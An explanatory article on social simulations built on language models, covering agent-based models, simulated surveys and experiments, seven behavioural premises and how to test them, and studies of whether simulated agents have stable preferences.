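# Behavioural assumptions in social simulations built on language models, and how they can be stated and tested

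## How language models are used to simulate people

A social simulation is a computer program that imitates a group of people, so that researchers can study situations that would be slow, expensive or impossible to arrange with real people. Since 2022, many researchers have built these programs on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The researcher describes a person and a situation in ordinary words, the model continues the text, and the program treats the continuation as the person's answer or action.

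Researchers simulated societies person by person long before language models existed. In an agent-based model, many agents act and react to one another, and the researcher observes the group patterns that result. Until recently, someone had to write every rule the agents followed.

### Schelling's board

The best-known example can be run without a computer. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), the economist Thomas Schelling placed 138 counters of two kinds, representing people of two groups, at random on a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, leaving 70 squares empty. A counter is content if at least half of its neighbours on the eight surrounding squares are of its own kind. A discontented counter moves to the nearest empty square where that condition holds. Its move may make its old or new neighbours discontented, and the moves continue until every counter is content.

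At the start, 43 counters were discontented. On average, 53 per cent of the neighbours of one kind of counter were from its own group, and 46 per cent for the other kind. Once the board had settled, the shares were about 83 and 80 per cent. The rules did not require that much separation, since a regular checkerboard would have left no counter discontented and kept the groups mixed. Schelling tried different orders of moving, which changed the layout but had little effect on its general character. He concluded that one usually cannot infer individual motives from the overall pattern.

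Real families may not behave like the counters, and Schelling presented the results as crude and abstract. But the agents' behaviour can be described in two sentences, so a reader who doubts the results can see exactly which assumptions to question. Anyone who thinks that prices or schools matter more can add a rule for them and repeat the exercise.

Models of opinion can be just as open. In one that Hegselmann and Krause published in 2002, each agent's opinion is a number between −1 and 1, and in every round the agent adopts the average opinion of those neighbours whose views lie within a distance ε of its own:

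x_i(t+1) = average of x_j(t) over all neighbours j with |x_i(t) − x_j(t)| ≤ ε

The population moves to a consensus when ε = 2, because every neighbour counts, but it can split into camps when ε is near 0.3. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024) rebuilt this model with language-model agents. Their program turns each agent's number into a short post, collects the posts of the neighbours within ε, and gives the language model those posts and a description of the agent. The language model then writes the agent's updated opinion in words, and another prompt converts the words back into a number. The language model's response to the description and posts thus replaces the averaging in the code, and as Ju and colleagues point out, nobody can tell from the instructions alone how the language model will interpret them.

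### One round of a simulated game

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far, and produces text by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. After "Can you come", the word "home" is likely and "bananas" is not, and changing "come" to "eat" reverses that. A description of a person at the top of the text likewise shifts the probabilities of everything that follows.

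The public goods game, a standard experiment on cooperation, is small enough to show the whole procedure. Four players receive 20 points each and decide separately how many to keep and how many to put into a common pool. Every point in the pool pays 0.4 points to each of the four players, whoever put it there. A player who contributes c points therefore ends the round with

20 − c + 0.4 × (all points in the pool).

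Each point a player contributes earns the group 1.6 points in total but returns only 0.4 to that player. The group therefore earns the most if everyone gives everything, but each player earns the most by giving nothing, whatever the others do. *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* reports an experiment with 182 male volunteers from a German university, in which four players who all gave everything would earn 32 points each. If one kept everything while the other three gave everything, the free-rider would earn 44 points and the others 24 each.

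Now suppose a language model plays all four parts. The program begins with a persona, which is text that specifies which person the model should play. A persona can be as short as "Ms. Olson" or as long as a life story. Here it might describe a 41-year-old nurse with two children.

The researcher then describes the situation to the model, often by reusing instructions written for human players nearly word for word. For example, CORE Econ, an economics teaching project, tells students that they will stay in the same group of four for ten rounds, will not know who the others are, and may contribute any number of tokens from 0 to 20.

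From the second round on, the player also needs a memory. The model carries nothing over from one request to the next unless the program puts it into the text, so the program adds a record of earlier contributions and earnings. A record of ten rounds fits easily, but a simulation that covers days of imagined time produces far more than the model can usefully read, so the program must choose which memories to include. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) scored every stored memory by how recently the agent had last retrieved it, how important the model had rated it on a scale from 1 to 10, and how closely it related to the present situation. The program added the three scores with equal weight and passed the highest-ranking memories to the model.

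The model then replies, perhaps with a few sentences of reasoning that end in "I will contribute 10." Because the program picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities, the same text can lead to a contribution of 10 on one run and 15 on the next.

The program has to convert the model's sentence into a move in the game. It finds the number in the sentence, checks that it lies between 0 and 20, and prompts the model again or discards the reply if it does not. Where only a few answers are possible, a researcher can instead compute the probability the model assigns to each permitted answer, without having it generate a sentence. The conversion was more elaborate in the town that Park and colleagues simulated, where the program turned an agent's statement of what it was doing into movement across a map.

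Finally, the program updates what the others see. If the four contributions are 20, 10, 10 and 0, the pool holds 40 points and pays each player 16.

| Player | Contributes | Keeps | Receives from pool | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 16 | 26 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 16 | 26 |
| D | 0 | 20 | 16 | 36 |

These figures go into the memory of all four agents, and the second round begins.

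The researcher has fixed the number of players, the endowment, the return of 0.4, the personas and the wording. Nobody has specified whether A, who gave the most and earned the least, will give less next time, whether B and C will follow A or D, or how much the four should differ to begin with. A hand-written model would settle each of these points with a line of code, such as "contribute what the others gave on average in the last round", and a critic could object to it. Here the behaviour comes from the language model's training and the prompt. To apply a result to people, the researcher has to assume that they would behave similarly.

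### Surveys, experiments and societies

Four papers that appeared between August 2022 and April 2023 set the pattern for most later work. They used simulated people for three purposes.

Argyle and colleagues used language models as survey respondents. They took data on real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, and turned each participant's details, such as race, gender, age, ideology, party and church attendance, into a first-person backstory. OpenAI's GPT-3 then completed sentences such as "In 2016, I voted for". In the simulated sample, Mitt Romney received 39.1 per cent of the vote in 2012, compared with 40.4 per cent among the people surveyed. Donald Trump's simulated share was 43.2 per cent in 2016, compared with 47.7 per cent in the survey, and 47.2 per cent in 2020, compared with 41.2 per cent. The model's training data did not extend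 to the 2020 election.

Those totals could be right by luck if errors in different groups cancelled out. Agreement was close for strong partisans, with 97 per cent of individual votes matching in every year. It was poor for independents who leaned to neither party, where only 53 per cent matched in 2020, little better than chance. The backstory included party and ideology, which made strong partisans' votes very easy to predict. Argyle and colleagues called such a set of respondents a "silicon sample", a term still in use.

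The second use is the simulated experiment. In an experiment, a treatment is a feature of the situation that the experimenter varies on purpose. In *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, human groups played the public goods game with or without the option to punish one another, so that option was the treatment. The groups without it were the control group, which shows what people do when the treatment is absent. If players are assigned to the two conditions at random, the two sets of players should be alike on average in everything else, so a difference in their contributions can be attributed to the treatment.

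The effect size measures how large that difference is, on a scale that allows comparison between studies. One common version divides the difference between the two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around their average. If players gave 12 points on average with punishment and 8 without, and the standard deviation was 5, the effect size would be (12 − 8) / 5 = 0.8. An effect can also be close to zero, as in *Does eye-tracking have an effect on economic behavior?*, where people who played a public goods game while a device followed their gaze kept the same number of tokens on average as people who played without it.

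Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) simulated four classic studies in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*. They suspected that experiments are harder to simulate than surveys, because political opinions and demographic facts occur together all over the internet, while what people do sometimes contradicts what they say. One was Stanley Milgram's study of obedience, in which an experimenter orders a participant to give a "learner" what appear to be increasingly strong electric shocks. A program supplied the narration and the model filled in the participant's actions. In one record, a simulated participant called Ms. Wagner reaches 315 volts, hears the learner pounding on the wall, asks the experimenter what to do and then presses the stop button.

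Aher and colleagues wrote new material for three of the four studies, including a new obedience scenario, because the models' training data probably described the originals. The largest model they tested reproduced the human finding in the Milgram study, in a bargaining game and in a task on sentences that mislead the reader. The fourth study tested the wisdom of crowds, in which many people's poor guesses can average out to a good one. Several newer models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, failed to reproduce this effect because most of the simulated participants gave the exact melting point of aluminium, leaving few errors to average out.

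Economists took up the method with Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023). *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* proposes a *Homo silicus* alongside *Homo economicus*, the imaginary person who always calculates correctly and has long been used in economic theory. One of its experiments is based on a question that Daniel Kahneman and colleagues asked Canadians in 1986, which was whether it is fair for a hardware store to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 on the morning after a snowstorm. About 82 per cent of the people asked called it unfair or very unfair. In the paper's revision of February 2026, GPT-4 answered as people of six political leanings, from socialist to libertarian, and the treatment was the new price, set at $16, $20, $40 or $100.

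The simulated respondents generally judged larger price increases less fair, and those on the right minded them less than those on the left. Kahneman's 1986 study varied neither the size of the increase nor the respondents' politics, so its answers cannot confirm these effects. The simulated answers were also very uniform, with all 100 identical in about half of the 24 combinations of price and politics.

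The template for the third use, the interacting society, is the town of 25 agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 on gpt-3.5-turbo, a version of ChatGPT. Each agent began with one paragraph about its job, character and acquaintances. The researchers gave Isabella, a café owner, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party, and gave Maria a secret crush on a student named Klaus. Over two simulated days, Isabella invited customers and friends, Maria helped to decorate and asked Klaus to come, and five agents turned up at the café at five o'clock, though the researchers had not scripted the invitations, Maria's date with Klaus or the arrivals.

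The town did much to popularize this kind of simulation, but Park and colleagues wanted convincing characters for games and interactive software, and they tested how convincing the agents were. They compared the agents to animated Disney characters. A party that looks plausible to a viewer is weak evidence about how invitations spread in a real town. The agents' errors included adding invented details to their memories and talking in a stiffly formal way.

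### What the simulations are for in 2026

A modest use of language models is to try out an experiment on simulated participants before paying human ones. Horton and colleagues, who have a financial interest in a company that offers software for such simulations, recommend this. A researcher can find out within minutes whether the wording of a question seems to matter, or which prices are worth testing, and then correct whatever the simulation got wrong by running the experiment on people.

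Other researchers rely on the simulation itself. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes how quickly their ambitions have grown. They use simulated societies to explain how cooperation, shifts of opinion and social norms arise, and to test content moderation rules and new designs for social media platforms. They also increasingly use the results to inform policy and public health decisions.

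Some researchers disagree with this direction. In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that many papers claim more predictive power than the models have, and that a simulation is useful to social science when it explains a pattern or suggests a hypothesis. Their example is Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation, which does not reproduce any actual city.

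## What a behavioural assumption is and when it can be tested

A behavioural assumption is a claim that simulated participants match a stated human population in a stated aspect of behaviour, when a conclusion drawn from the simulation depends on that match. Simulations also contain parameters, design choices and findings. A small model of how new products spread shows how these differ from behavioural assumptions.

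In 1969, Frank Bass published a model of how new products spread. Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, in *Too human to model*, use it to examine what changes when a language model replaces hand-written rules. In the agent-based version, each agent who has not yet bought the product has two chances to buy it in each step, which usually represents a year. Advertising persuades the agent with probability p, and neighbours do so with probability q times the share of them who already own the product. If p is 0.01 and q is 0.15, an agent with four owners among ten neighbours has a 1 per cent chance of buying because of advertising and a 6 per cent chance because of the neighbours.

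Here p and q are parameters, numbers that a researcher can estimate from sales figures and change without rewriting the rule. Letting a step stand for a year is a design choice. The behavioural assumption is that real buyers respond to advertisements and acquaintances in roughly this way. The finding is that simulated ownership grows slowly at first, then speeds up and levels off.

Zeng and colleagues then imagine a language model playing 100 consumers, among them Novy, who loves gadgets, and Stony, who distrusts change. The two talk about the product once a year and decide whether to buy it. The simulation no longer uses p or q, and some of the design choices are now behavioural assumptions. A researcher who gives Novy and Stony ten rounds of talk assumes that one short conversation can represent a year of meetings, and Zeng and colleagues point out that there is no established method for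 checking this. It can also be hard to tell findings from assumptions. If the persona describes Stony as cautious and Stony buys late, the late purchase only reflects what the researcher wrote in the persona.

### The argument from simulation to people

Suppose that simulated players of the public goods game contribute more when they can punish one another. A researcher concludes that the residents of a housing co-operative would pay more towards shared repairs if they could fine one another. As Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, point out, such uses rest on an implicit assumption that the agents reproduce the relevant behaviour of the people they represent. Written out in full, the inference has seven premises:

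1. Simulated participants have stable preferences. One that is generous in this round, or on this run of the program, is still generous in the next, unless something has happened that would change a person.
2. Simulated participants respond to the treatment as people do, in the same direction and by a similar amount.
3. The change in the prompt that introduces the treatment changes only the treatment. The model does not take it as a sign that something else about the situation is different too.
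4. The personas reproduce the differences between people. The simulated group varies as much as the human group, and the same kinds of people stand at each end.
5. Agents react to one another, and adapt over time, as people do.
6. The result does not depend on details of wording or design that should make no difference.
7. Where someone has compared simulated and human behaviour and found agreement, that agreement extends to the untested setting that the conclusion is about.

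If all seven premises hold, the researcher may conclude that the residents would behave as the simulated players did. The last premise has to justify applying results from an anonymous game played for points to a group of neighbours with a leaking roof.

When one premise fails, the results can make another appear to hold. For example, the mention of punishment might make the model respond as if it were in a famous economics experiment, and contributions might rise for that reason. The prompt would then have changed more than the treatment, but the results would look just like a human response to punishment. A false premise does not make the conclusion false. Fines may well work in the co-operative, but the simulation would not be a reason to think so.

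### Which claims need which premises

Few claims need all seven premises at full strength.

| Premise | Suggesting a hypothesis | Explaining a mechanism | Forecasting a policy's effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Stable preferences | Not needed | If the mechanism relies on lasting motives | Needed |
| 2. Human-like response to treatments | Helpful | In direction | In direction and amount |
| 3. Only the treatment changes | Helpful | Needed | Needed |
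| 4. Differences between people | Not needed | If the mechanism relies on them | Needed |
| 5. Human-like interaction | Not needed | If the mechanism involves interaction | Needed |
| 6. No dependence on irrelevant details | Helpful | Needed | Needed |
| 7. Extension to the untested setting | Not needed | If the explanation is to apply there | Needed |

A researcher who uses a simulation to get ideas for an experiment doesn't need any behavioural assumptions, because the experiment on people will show whether the ideas hold. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) call this approach simulate-then-validate in *This human study did not involve human subjects*. If the agents respond nothing like people, the ideas will mostly waste the participants' time, but they won't mislead anyone for long.

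Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) keep to this modest kind of claim in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*. They simulated the market around benchmarks, the standard tests on which AI companies compete. Language models played institutions, such as a company's strategy team or a regulator, while 51 groups of consumers followed fixed rules. When the testers kept the details of their tests private, the gap between test scores and consumer satisfaction shrank on most benchmarks and widened on a few. Dave and colleagues list what they set by hand, including how much each group of consumers needs each ability, and present the result as something to investigate in the real market.

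Explanations require more of the agents. The claim that punishment raises contributions because free-riders fear it describes a process, so the agents have to respond to the threat, and to one another, broadly as people do. Whether they also have to differ from one another as people do depends on the process. Schelling's counters all followed one rule, and the board still segregated. In the threshold models of the sociologist Mark Granovetter, which Wu and colleagues also discuss, small differences can determine the outcome. For example, in a crowd of 100 people, one person will riot alone, another will join once one other person has started, a third needs two others, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the person who needs one companion is replaced by someone who needs two, only the first person riots, although the average threshold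 has risen by just 0.01. Wu and colleagues therefore want researchers to match their checks to the amount of variety that the question requires.

Forecasts often come from the opposite order, validate-then-simulate, in which a researcher shows that the agents match people in one setting and then uses the agents alone in another. Hullman and colleagues found that the difference between the two settings varies widely. Some researchers change only the number of rounds in a game. Others claim to predict behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words, or propose to simulate people of the past, from whom nobody can collect new data.

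Research on AI agents for their own sake does not need the premises about human likeness. If a researcher wants to know what prices shopping programs built on language models reach when they haggle with one another, those programs are the population of interest, and whether people would haggle the same way does not matter. The study still needs clean treatments and results that hold when the wording changes, because a claim about AI agents can also depend on how a prompt happens to be phrased. The researcher needs the premises about human likeness only when using the prices to draw conclusions about human markets.

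### Turning "realistic" into something that can fail

No test can refute the statement "the agents are realistic", because it does not specify which people or behaviour the agents should resemble, or how closely. Vague targets are also common in related research. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, searched 2,143 papers from eight leading journals and found 27 that used language models to measure a social concept, in 50 tasks. In 29 of the tasks, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it. In one, they asked the model whether a post was offensive without explaining what would count. Nearly all the tasks involved labelling text, and only two of the papers simulated survey participants, so these figures are evidence about researchers' habits more than about simulations.

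A premise becomes testable once it names a population, a behaviour that someone can measure, a human reference value, a tolerance fixed before the simulation runs, and a result that would count as failure. Liu and colleagues supply material for an example. They reconstructed 12 published experiments for simulated participants and scored only those effects that later human research supports. In one of the 12, from 1993, students thought that their fellow students were more comfortable with drinking on campus than they were themselves. For that effect, "the agents are realistic" could become:

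> Simulated American college students will rate the average student as more comfortable with campus drinking than they rate themselves, with an effect size between 0.4 and 1.4. An effect size outside that range counts as failure.

The range comes from results with people. The original effect size was 1.31, and three later publications that Liu and colleagues list put it at 0.44, 0.70 and 1.04. All three values fall outside a tolerance of 0.2 on either side of the original, so the human students in those studies would have failed the test. The gap can be even larger. People offer more money to a partner who can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing, than to one who has to accept it. The original effect size for this difference was 1.58, but two of the three later sources report about 0.4. Some of this spread arises because the later studies did not always repeat the same comparison.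 A researcher therefore has to choose which human value to use as the reference and explain why.

The right tolerance depends on how the model will be used. In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) adopt a definition from the simulation literature under which a model is valid if its output "has the accuracy required for the model's intended purpose". A co-operative can accept a large error in the estimate of how much fines help or hurt if it only wants to know which they do, but not if it plans next year's repair budget around the fines.

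Fixing the tolerance in advance matters because researchers can adjust so much in a simulation. A researcher who dislikes the first result can try another model, a longer persona or a different way of extracting answers, and then set a tolerance that the closest match meets. Desai and colleagues found that researchers often justified such choices by intuition, or by examples that might not carry over to other tasks.

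The test should also include cases in which people show no effect, because a model that produces effects in nearly every experiment will do well on a test made up only of experiments that found one. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison with 156 published experiments, in which language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81 per cent of the main effects. But of the effects that were not significant in the human samples, up to 83 per cent were significant in the simulation, depending on the model.

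Some of the seven premises are easier to check than others. A researcher can find out whether irrelevant wording changes the result just by running the simulation again with different wording. Testing for human-like responses, differences and interaction requires human data. The seventh premise, which concerns untested settings, can't be tested directly, because a setting is no longer untested once someone collects human results there. Researchers can only gather indirect evidence, for example by holding back some human results and checking how well the agents predict them.

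### Why believable agents are weak evidence

Many researchers have relied on subjective assessments, which are easier than testing a behavioural assumption. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies, found through a search in March 2025, in which language-model agents interact in order to imitate human social behaviour. Fifteen relied solely on subjective assessments, and 22 used them as the main form of validation. Such an assessment might involve paid online workers who guess whether a conversation is human, researchers who notice a familiar pattern in the results, or another language model that rates how plausible the agents are. Most of the studies also reported a single run, although results can vary between runs. About half the studies made no objective comparison with anything outside the simulation, though the exact counts could shift a little because only one person classified the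 studies.

Believability is a reasonable first check, since we would learn little about people from agents that talk nonsense. But it is poor evidence for the seven premises, partly because raters judge the text. A simulation of how a platform's algorithm affects its users depends on which posts the agents share and whom they follow, and how well the posts are written has little bearing on either. Raters are also unreliable judges of the text. Larooij and Törnberg cite research in which lay people struggled to tell machine writing from human writing, while statistical comparisons of the same kind of material found clear differences. The models' replies were longer, more polite and more articulate.

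A rater who reads one answer at a time also cannot see how the answers vary. In the snow-shovel experiment by Horton and colleagues, the answers were identical, but each was believable on its own. One study in the review compared agents with real Reddit users and found that early likes and dislikes swayed the agents more than they sway people. Nobody could have noticed this from reading the posts.

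People often behave in ways that others don't expect. Before Milgram ran his obedience study, students who heard it described expected hardly anyone to continue to the highest shock. In the experiment, 26 of 40 participants did, so those students would have rated an accurate simulation as unrealistic.

Liu and colleagues add a practical complaint: a verdict of "human" or "not human" does not tell the researcher which behaviour to fix.

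### Do the assumptions have to be true?

In 1953, Milton Friedman argued that economists could worry less about their assumptions. In a passage quoted on the economics site Evonomics, he says that one can predict an expert billiard player's shots by supposing that the player calculates the angles from mathematical formulas. Nobody thinks players do this, but Friedman argues that they would not be experts unless they could somehow reach essentially the same result. A defender of language-model simulations can similarly argue that the agents need no real preferences or fears, as long as the simulation's predictions are right.

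Much of this is compatible with the seven premises, because they concern what the agents do and leave open what goes on inside them. "Stable preferences" can just mean that the agents choose as they would if their preferences were stable. Friedman's standard is also stricter than it may sound, because by that standard a believable agent that predicts badly is worthless. It is hard to know how far Friedman would have taken the argument. Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, finds so many ambiguities and inconsistencies in the essay that readers can draw several different positions from it.

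The argument is weakest when the successful prediction is of a group pattern, because many sets of individual rules can produce the same one. Suppose the average contribution in a public goods game falls from 10 points to 5 over ten rounds. All four players may be slowly learning that they earn more by keeping their points. Or one player may give nothing from the start, while the other three, who are willing to give about as much as the group does, keep lowering their contributions to match. Contributions can recover in the second group if the free-rider leaves, but they keep falling in the first.

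Larooij and Törnberg write that an agent-based model can show that an explanation is sufficient to produce a pattern, but not that it is necessary. In Schelling's model, mild preferences are enough to separate two groups. But banks can also segregate a city by refusing mortgages in certain districts, and a law against that practice would not change those preferences. When a simulation uses a language model, the pattern may also appear because the model was trained on published research describing it and is reproducing what that research reported.

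The difference between the rules starts to matter when something changes the situation, as a policy does. Lucas made this case in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) against the statistical models that economists used to advise governments. Those models predicted the effects of a new policy by assuming that relationships found in past data would stay the same. But those relationships result from people's decisions, which depend on what people expect, including what they expect from the government.

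One of Lucas's examples uses Friedman's own theory of consumption. People spend a fixed share k of their permanent income, which is roughly what they can count on over the years. Their income in any single year also has a temporary part that goes up and down. An economist who has only the yearly figures, and fits a straight line to spending and income, will find the slope

k × Var(permanent) / [Var(permanent) + Var(temporary)]

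where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If k is 0.9 and the permanent part has four times the variance of the temporary part, the slope is 0.9 × 4/5 = 0.72. The line will forecast spending well for as long as incomes keep varying as they did. Now the government pays everyone a bonus of $100 and makes clear that it will never do so again. The line predicts $72 of extra spending per person. The people in the theory spend almost nothing extra, because their permanent income has hardly changed. Had the government raised their income by $100 a year for good, they would have spent $90 of it.

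Lucas granted that the models forecast well in the short term, but held that this success "provides no evidence of the accuracy to be expected" when someone simulates a new policy. A similar limit applies to a language model that matches past human data, because the people in those data lived under the old rules. The language model may have an advantage, though. A slope of 0.72 does not change with an announcement, whereas a researcher can put the announcement into the prompt, and the agents may then save the bonus as people would. A good fit to past behaviour does not show whether they will, so this needs testing. By Friedman's own standard, the predictions that count are those about what people do after the rules have changed. For the housing co-operative, the best evidence would be human results from other groups, before and after they introduced fines.

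## Stable preferences

The first premise is that simulated participants have stable preferences. Researchers who test it look for four different properties, and all of them go by the name of stability. For a simulated resident of the housing co-operative, they would be:

- Coherence: her choices do not contradict one another.
- Follow-through: what she does agrees with the preferences she stated beforehand.
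- Repeatability: she answers the same way when someone repeats the question or asks it in another setting.
- Persistence: after a long conversation, she is still the person the persona describes.

An agent can have some of these properties without the others. For example, an agent that splits every sum equally, whichever persona it receives, is coherent and repeatable, but its persona cannot persist because the persona never affected its choices.

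### Choices that contradict one another

Economists can use purchases alone to test whether preferences are coherent. Suppose an agent has $10 to spend on coffee and tea. When coffee costs $1 and tea $2, it buys two coffees and four teas. When the prices swap, it buys four coffees and two teas.

| Prices | Cost of 2 coffees and 4 teas | Cost of 4 coffees and 2 teas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coffee $1, tea $2 | $10 (bought) | $8 |
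| Coffee $2, tea $1 | $8 | $10 (bought) |

Both times, the agent turned down the bundle that was $2 cheaper. If it prefers two coffees and four teas, it should have bought them the second time and spent the remaining $2 on more of either. If it prefers the other bundle, it should have bought that one the first time, for the same reason. As long as the agent would rather have more than less, no fixed ranking of the bundles explains both purchases.

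The general rule is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP. Write x_t for the bundle bought on occasion t, p_t for the prices on that occasion, and p_t · x_s for what another bundle x_s would have cost at those prices. An agent reveals that it prefers x_t to x_s if it buys x_t when x_s costs no more, or if a chain of such purchases leads from one to the other. GARP then requires

p_s · x_t ≥ p_s · x_s

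so that x_t was not the cheaper of the two when the agent bought x_s. In the example it was, at $8 against $10. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of purchases satisfies this condition exactly when some fixed utility function, which gives every bundle a score, could have produced them all.

Afriat also proposed the critical cost efficiency index, which measures how badly an agent fails. A bundle counts as rejected only if it cost at most a fraction e of what the agent spent, and the index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. A fully consistent agent scores 1. Here the rejected bundles cost 80 per cent of the budget, so the index is 0.8, as if the agent had wasted a fifth of its money.

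*Revealed Rationality* (2026) suggests running the test on a language model by giving it a role, a list of prices and an income, then asking what it would buy. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected 25 decisions from GPT in each of several domains, including risk and consumption. The decisions were highly consistent, sometimes more so than people's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that such results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the domain.

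A high score is weak support for the premise, because the test doesn't compare the agent's tastes with human ones. An agent that spends its whole income on coffee at any price would score highly, since its choices never contradict each other.

### Stated preferences and later conduct

Anyone who sets up a simulation by giving the agents a questionnaire, and then relies on the answers, needs the agents to act in line with them. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, tested this with three open models released in 2024, using the trust game. One player receives $10 and decides how much to send to another. The amount sent is tripled, and the second player decides how much to return. Before the game, each model predicted how much people of different ages, education or personality would send. It then played the game in the roles of 50 such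 people.

The researchers compared the predicted order of the groups with the order in the game, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. When the models had to predict dollar amounts, the median correlation across nine characteristics was 0.83 for Gemma 2 27B, 0.50 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.00 for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. All three correctly predicted the order for openness, a personality trait, but their predictions of how much of the variation in payments it would explain were off by more than 50 percentage points. A researcher who relied on these predictions would have known which personas would send more, but not how strongly openness was related to the amount.

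Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, tested whether agents' conversations matched their earlier answers. For each of nine topics, from taxes to Coca-Cola and Pepsi, they created 4,800 agents by varying age, gender, region, type of neighbourhood, education and instructions about the topic. Some agents received no such instructions, and others were told to lean one way or to hold a firm view. Each agent rated a statement such as "Taxes help to meet the needs of society" from 1 to 5, and answered nine yes-or-no questions about how easily others change its mind. The researchers then paired agents with different answers and let them talk for up to five turns each. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, scored each pair's agreement from 1 to 5.

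Six hypotheses about how the survey answers should predict agreement come from theories of attitudes and persuasion. The middle column shows the results for Gemma 3 12B, the largest of the nine models tested.

| Hypothesis | Result for Gemma 3 12B | Models that passed, out of 9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The further apart two agents' preferences are, the less they agree | Agreement fell from 3.76 to 1.90 | 5 |
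| Telling both agents to hold firm views raises agreement between like-minded agents and lowers it between opposed ones | It rose in both cases, by 0.48 and 0.20 | 1 |
| Two agents who share a dislike agree as much as two who share a liking | 2.6 against 4.8 | 0 |
| Between agents with the same preference, the topic makes no difference | Agreement differed by up to 0.71 | 0 |
| More open agents agree more | They did | 7 |
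| Among opposed agents, the least open agree least | They agreed most | 1 |

Mooney and colleagues conclude that the agents look human in aggregate but fail closer examination. Some of these failures may be measurement errors. In one published conversation, both agents prefer autumn to spring. One calls autumn the best, and the other answers "Absolutely not" and complains that spring is muddy. The judge gave them a 2. Two agents who both opposed immigration scored 1, while two who both said they preferred mountains to beaches scored 5. The judge seems to have treated a shared "no" to the opening question as disagreement. This would lower the scores for shared dislikes and create differences between topics.

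The test of the hypothesis about topics is also hard to pass because a model passes only if the difference is not significant, and with enough conversations even a trivial difference becomes significant. No people held these conversations, so nobody knows how many of the six tests a human sample would pass.

The results on firm views and openness are harder to explain away because they concern opposed agents, who did not share a dislike. In both cases, the agents agreed more than their survey answers implied. However, all nine models were small (0.6 to 12 billion parameters), and the leading models of late 2026 may do better.

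### The same preference in another setting

*What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper by Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), examines whether models' preferences are repeatable across settings. It tests ten open models, most of which can run on a single graphics card. The first test is the dictator game, in which Player A offers Player B a share of a pot of money. If B refuses, A keeps everything, so a purely selfish A offers nothing. Most of the models offered close to half, whatever the size of the pot, but Gemma 3 27B consistently offered nothing.

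To turn the offers into preferences, the researchers used a model of fairness that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. In their version, an offer of p is worth

(1 − p) − α × max(1 − 2p, 0) − β × max(2p − 1, 0)

to Player A, plus some random variation. The first term is the money A keeps. The number α measures how much A dislikes having more than B, and β how much A dislikes having less. If α is 0.4, keeping everything is worth 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and an equal split is worth 0.5, so A keeps everything. If α is 1.5, keeping everything is worth −0.5, and A splits the pot.

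Cook and colleagues cite human averages of about 0.4 and 0.5 for the two dislikes. In eight of the ten models, α was between about 1.5 and 3.7. These models therefore had a coherent preference for equality, but a much stronger one than people have.

The preference also depended on how the researchers described the game. Mistral Small 3.2 recommended an offer of about 6 per cent when it advised Player A, but offered about 51 per cent when it played Player A itself. Another version kept the same pattern of payoffs but described a currency trader deciding what discount to offer a buyer. In that version, offers moved towards zero, and the two Llama 4 models offered nothing. The models' written reasoning suggests that offers fell partly because the models no longer recognised a famous experiment.

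The trading version changes the social situation, unlike a change of layout or punctuation. People also give less when the recipient is more distant or anonymous, so a simulated participant who is generous at home and less generous at work may be realistic. To find out, a researcher needs human results for both versions.

Personas had little effect on the preference in most of the models tested. The researchers gave seven of the models descriptions of 60 fictional Americans to play. The choice of persona accounted for about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but for less than 6 per cent in each of the other six. Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant called Kathleen, offered 45 per cent, which was close to its usual offer, but gave a new reason for it, her professional sense of balance.

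A control vector had more effect. To make one, the researchers recorded the model's internal activity on pairs of prompts that differed in a few words, such as "a rationally optimizing agent" and "a fair and equitable agent", and calculated the difference. Adding a multiple of that difference to the model's activity while it played moved its offers towards nothing or towards half. Researchers can use this to make agents as generous as the people they want to study, but they cannot then report that generosity as a finding, because it is a parameter they set.

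The preferences were less orderly in a game about patience. A job-seeker receives a benefit b each day and one job offer with a wage w. Accepting means earning that wage every day from then on. If d is the value today of a dollar received tomorrow, and V the expected value of still searching tomorrow, a consistent job-seeker accepts when

w / (1 − d) ≥ b + d × V

The lowest wage that a model accepts therefore reveals its d. The larger models usually had a clear wage threshold, while the smallest, Mistral 7B, accepted almost any wage. For most models the average d lay between 0.2 and 0.8, far below usual estimates for people. Even at 0.8, $100 in ten days is worth only about $11 today.

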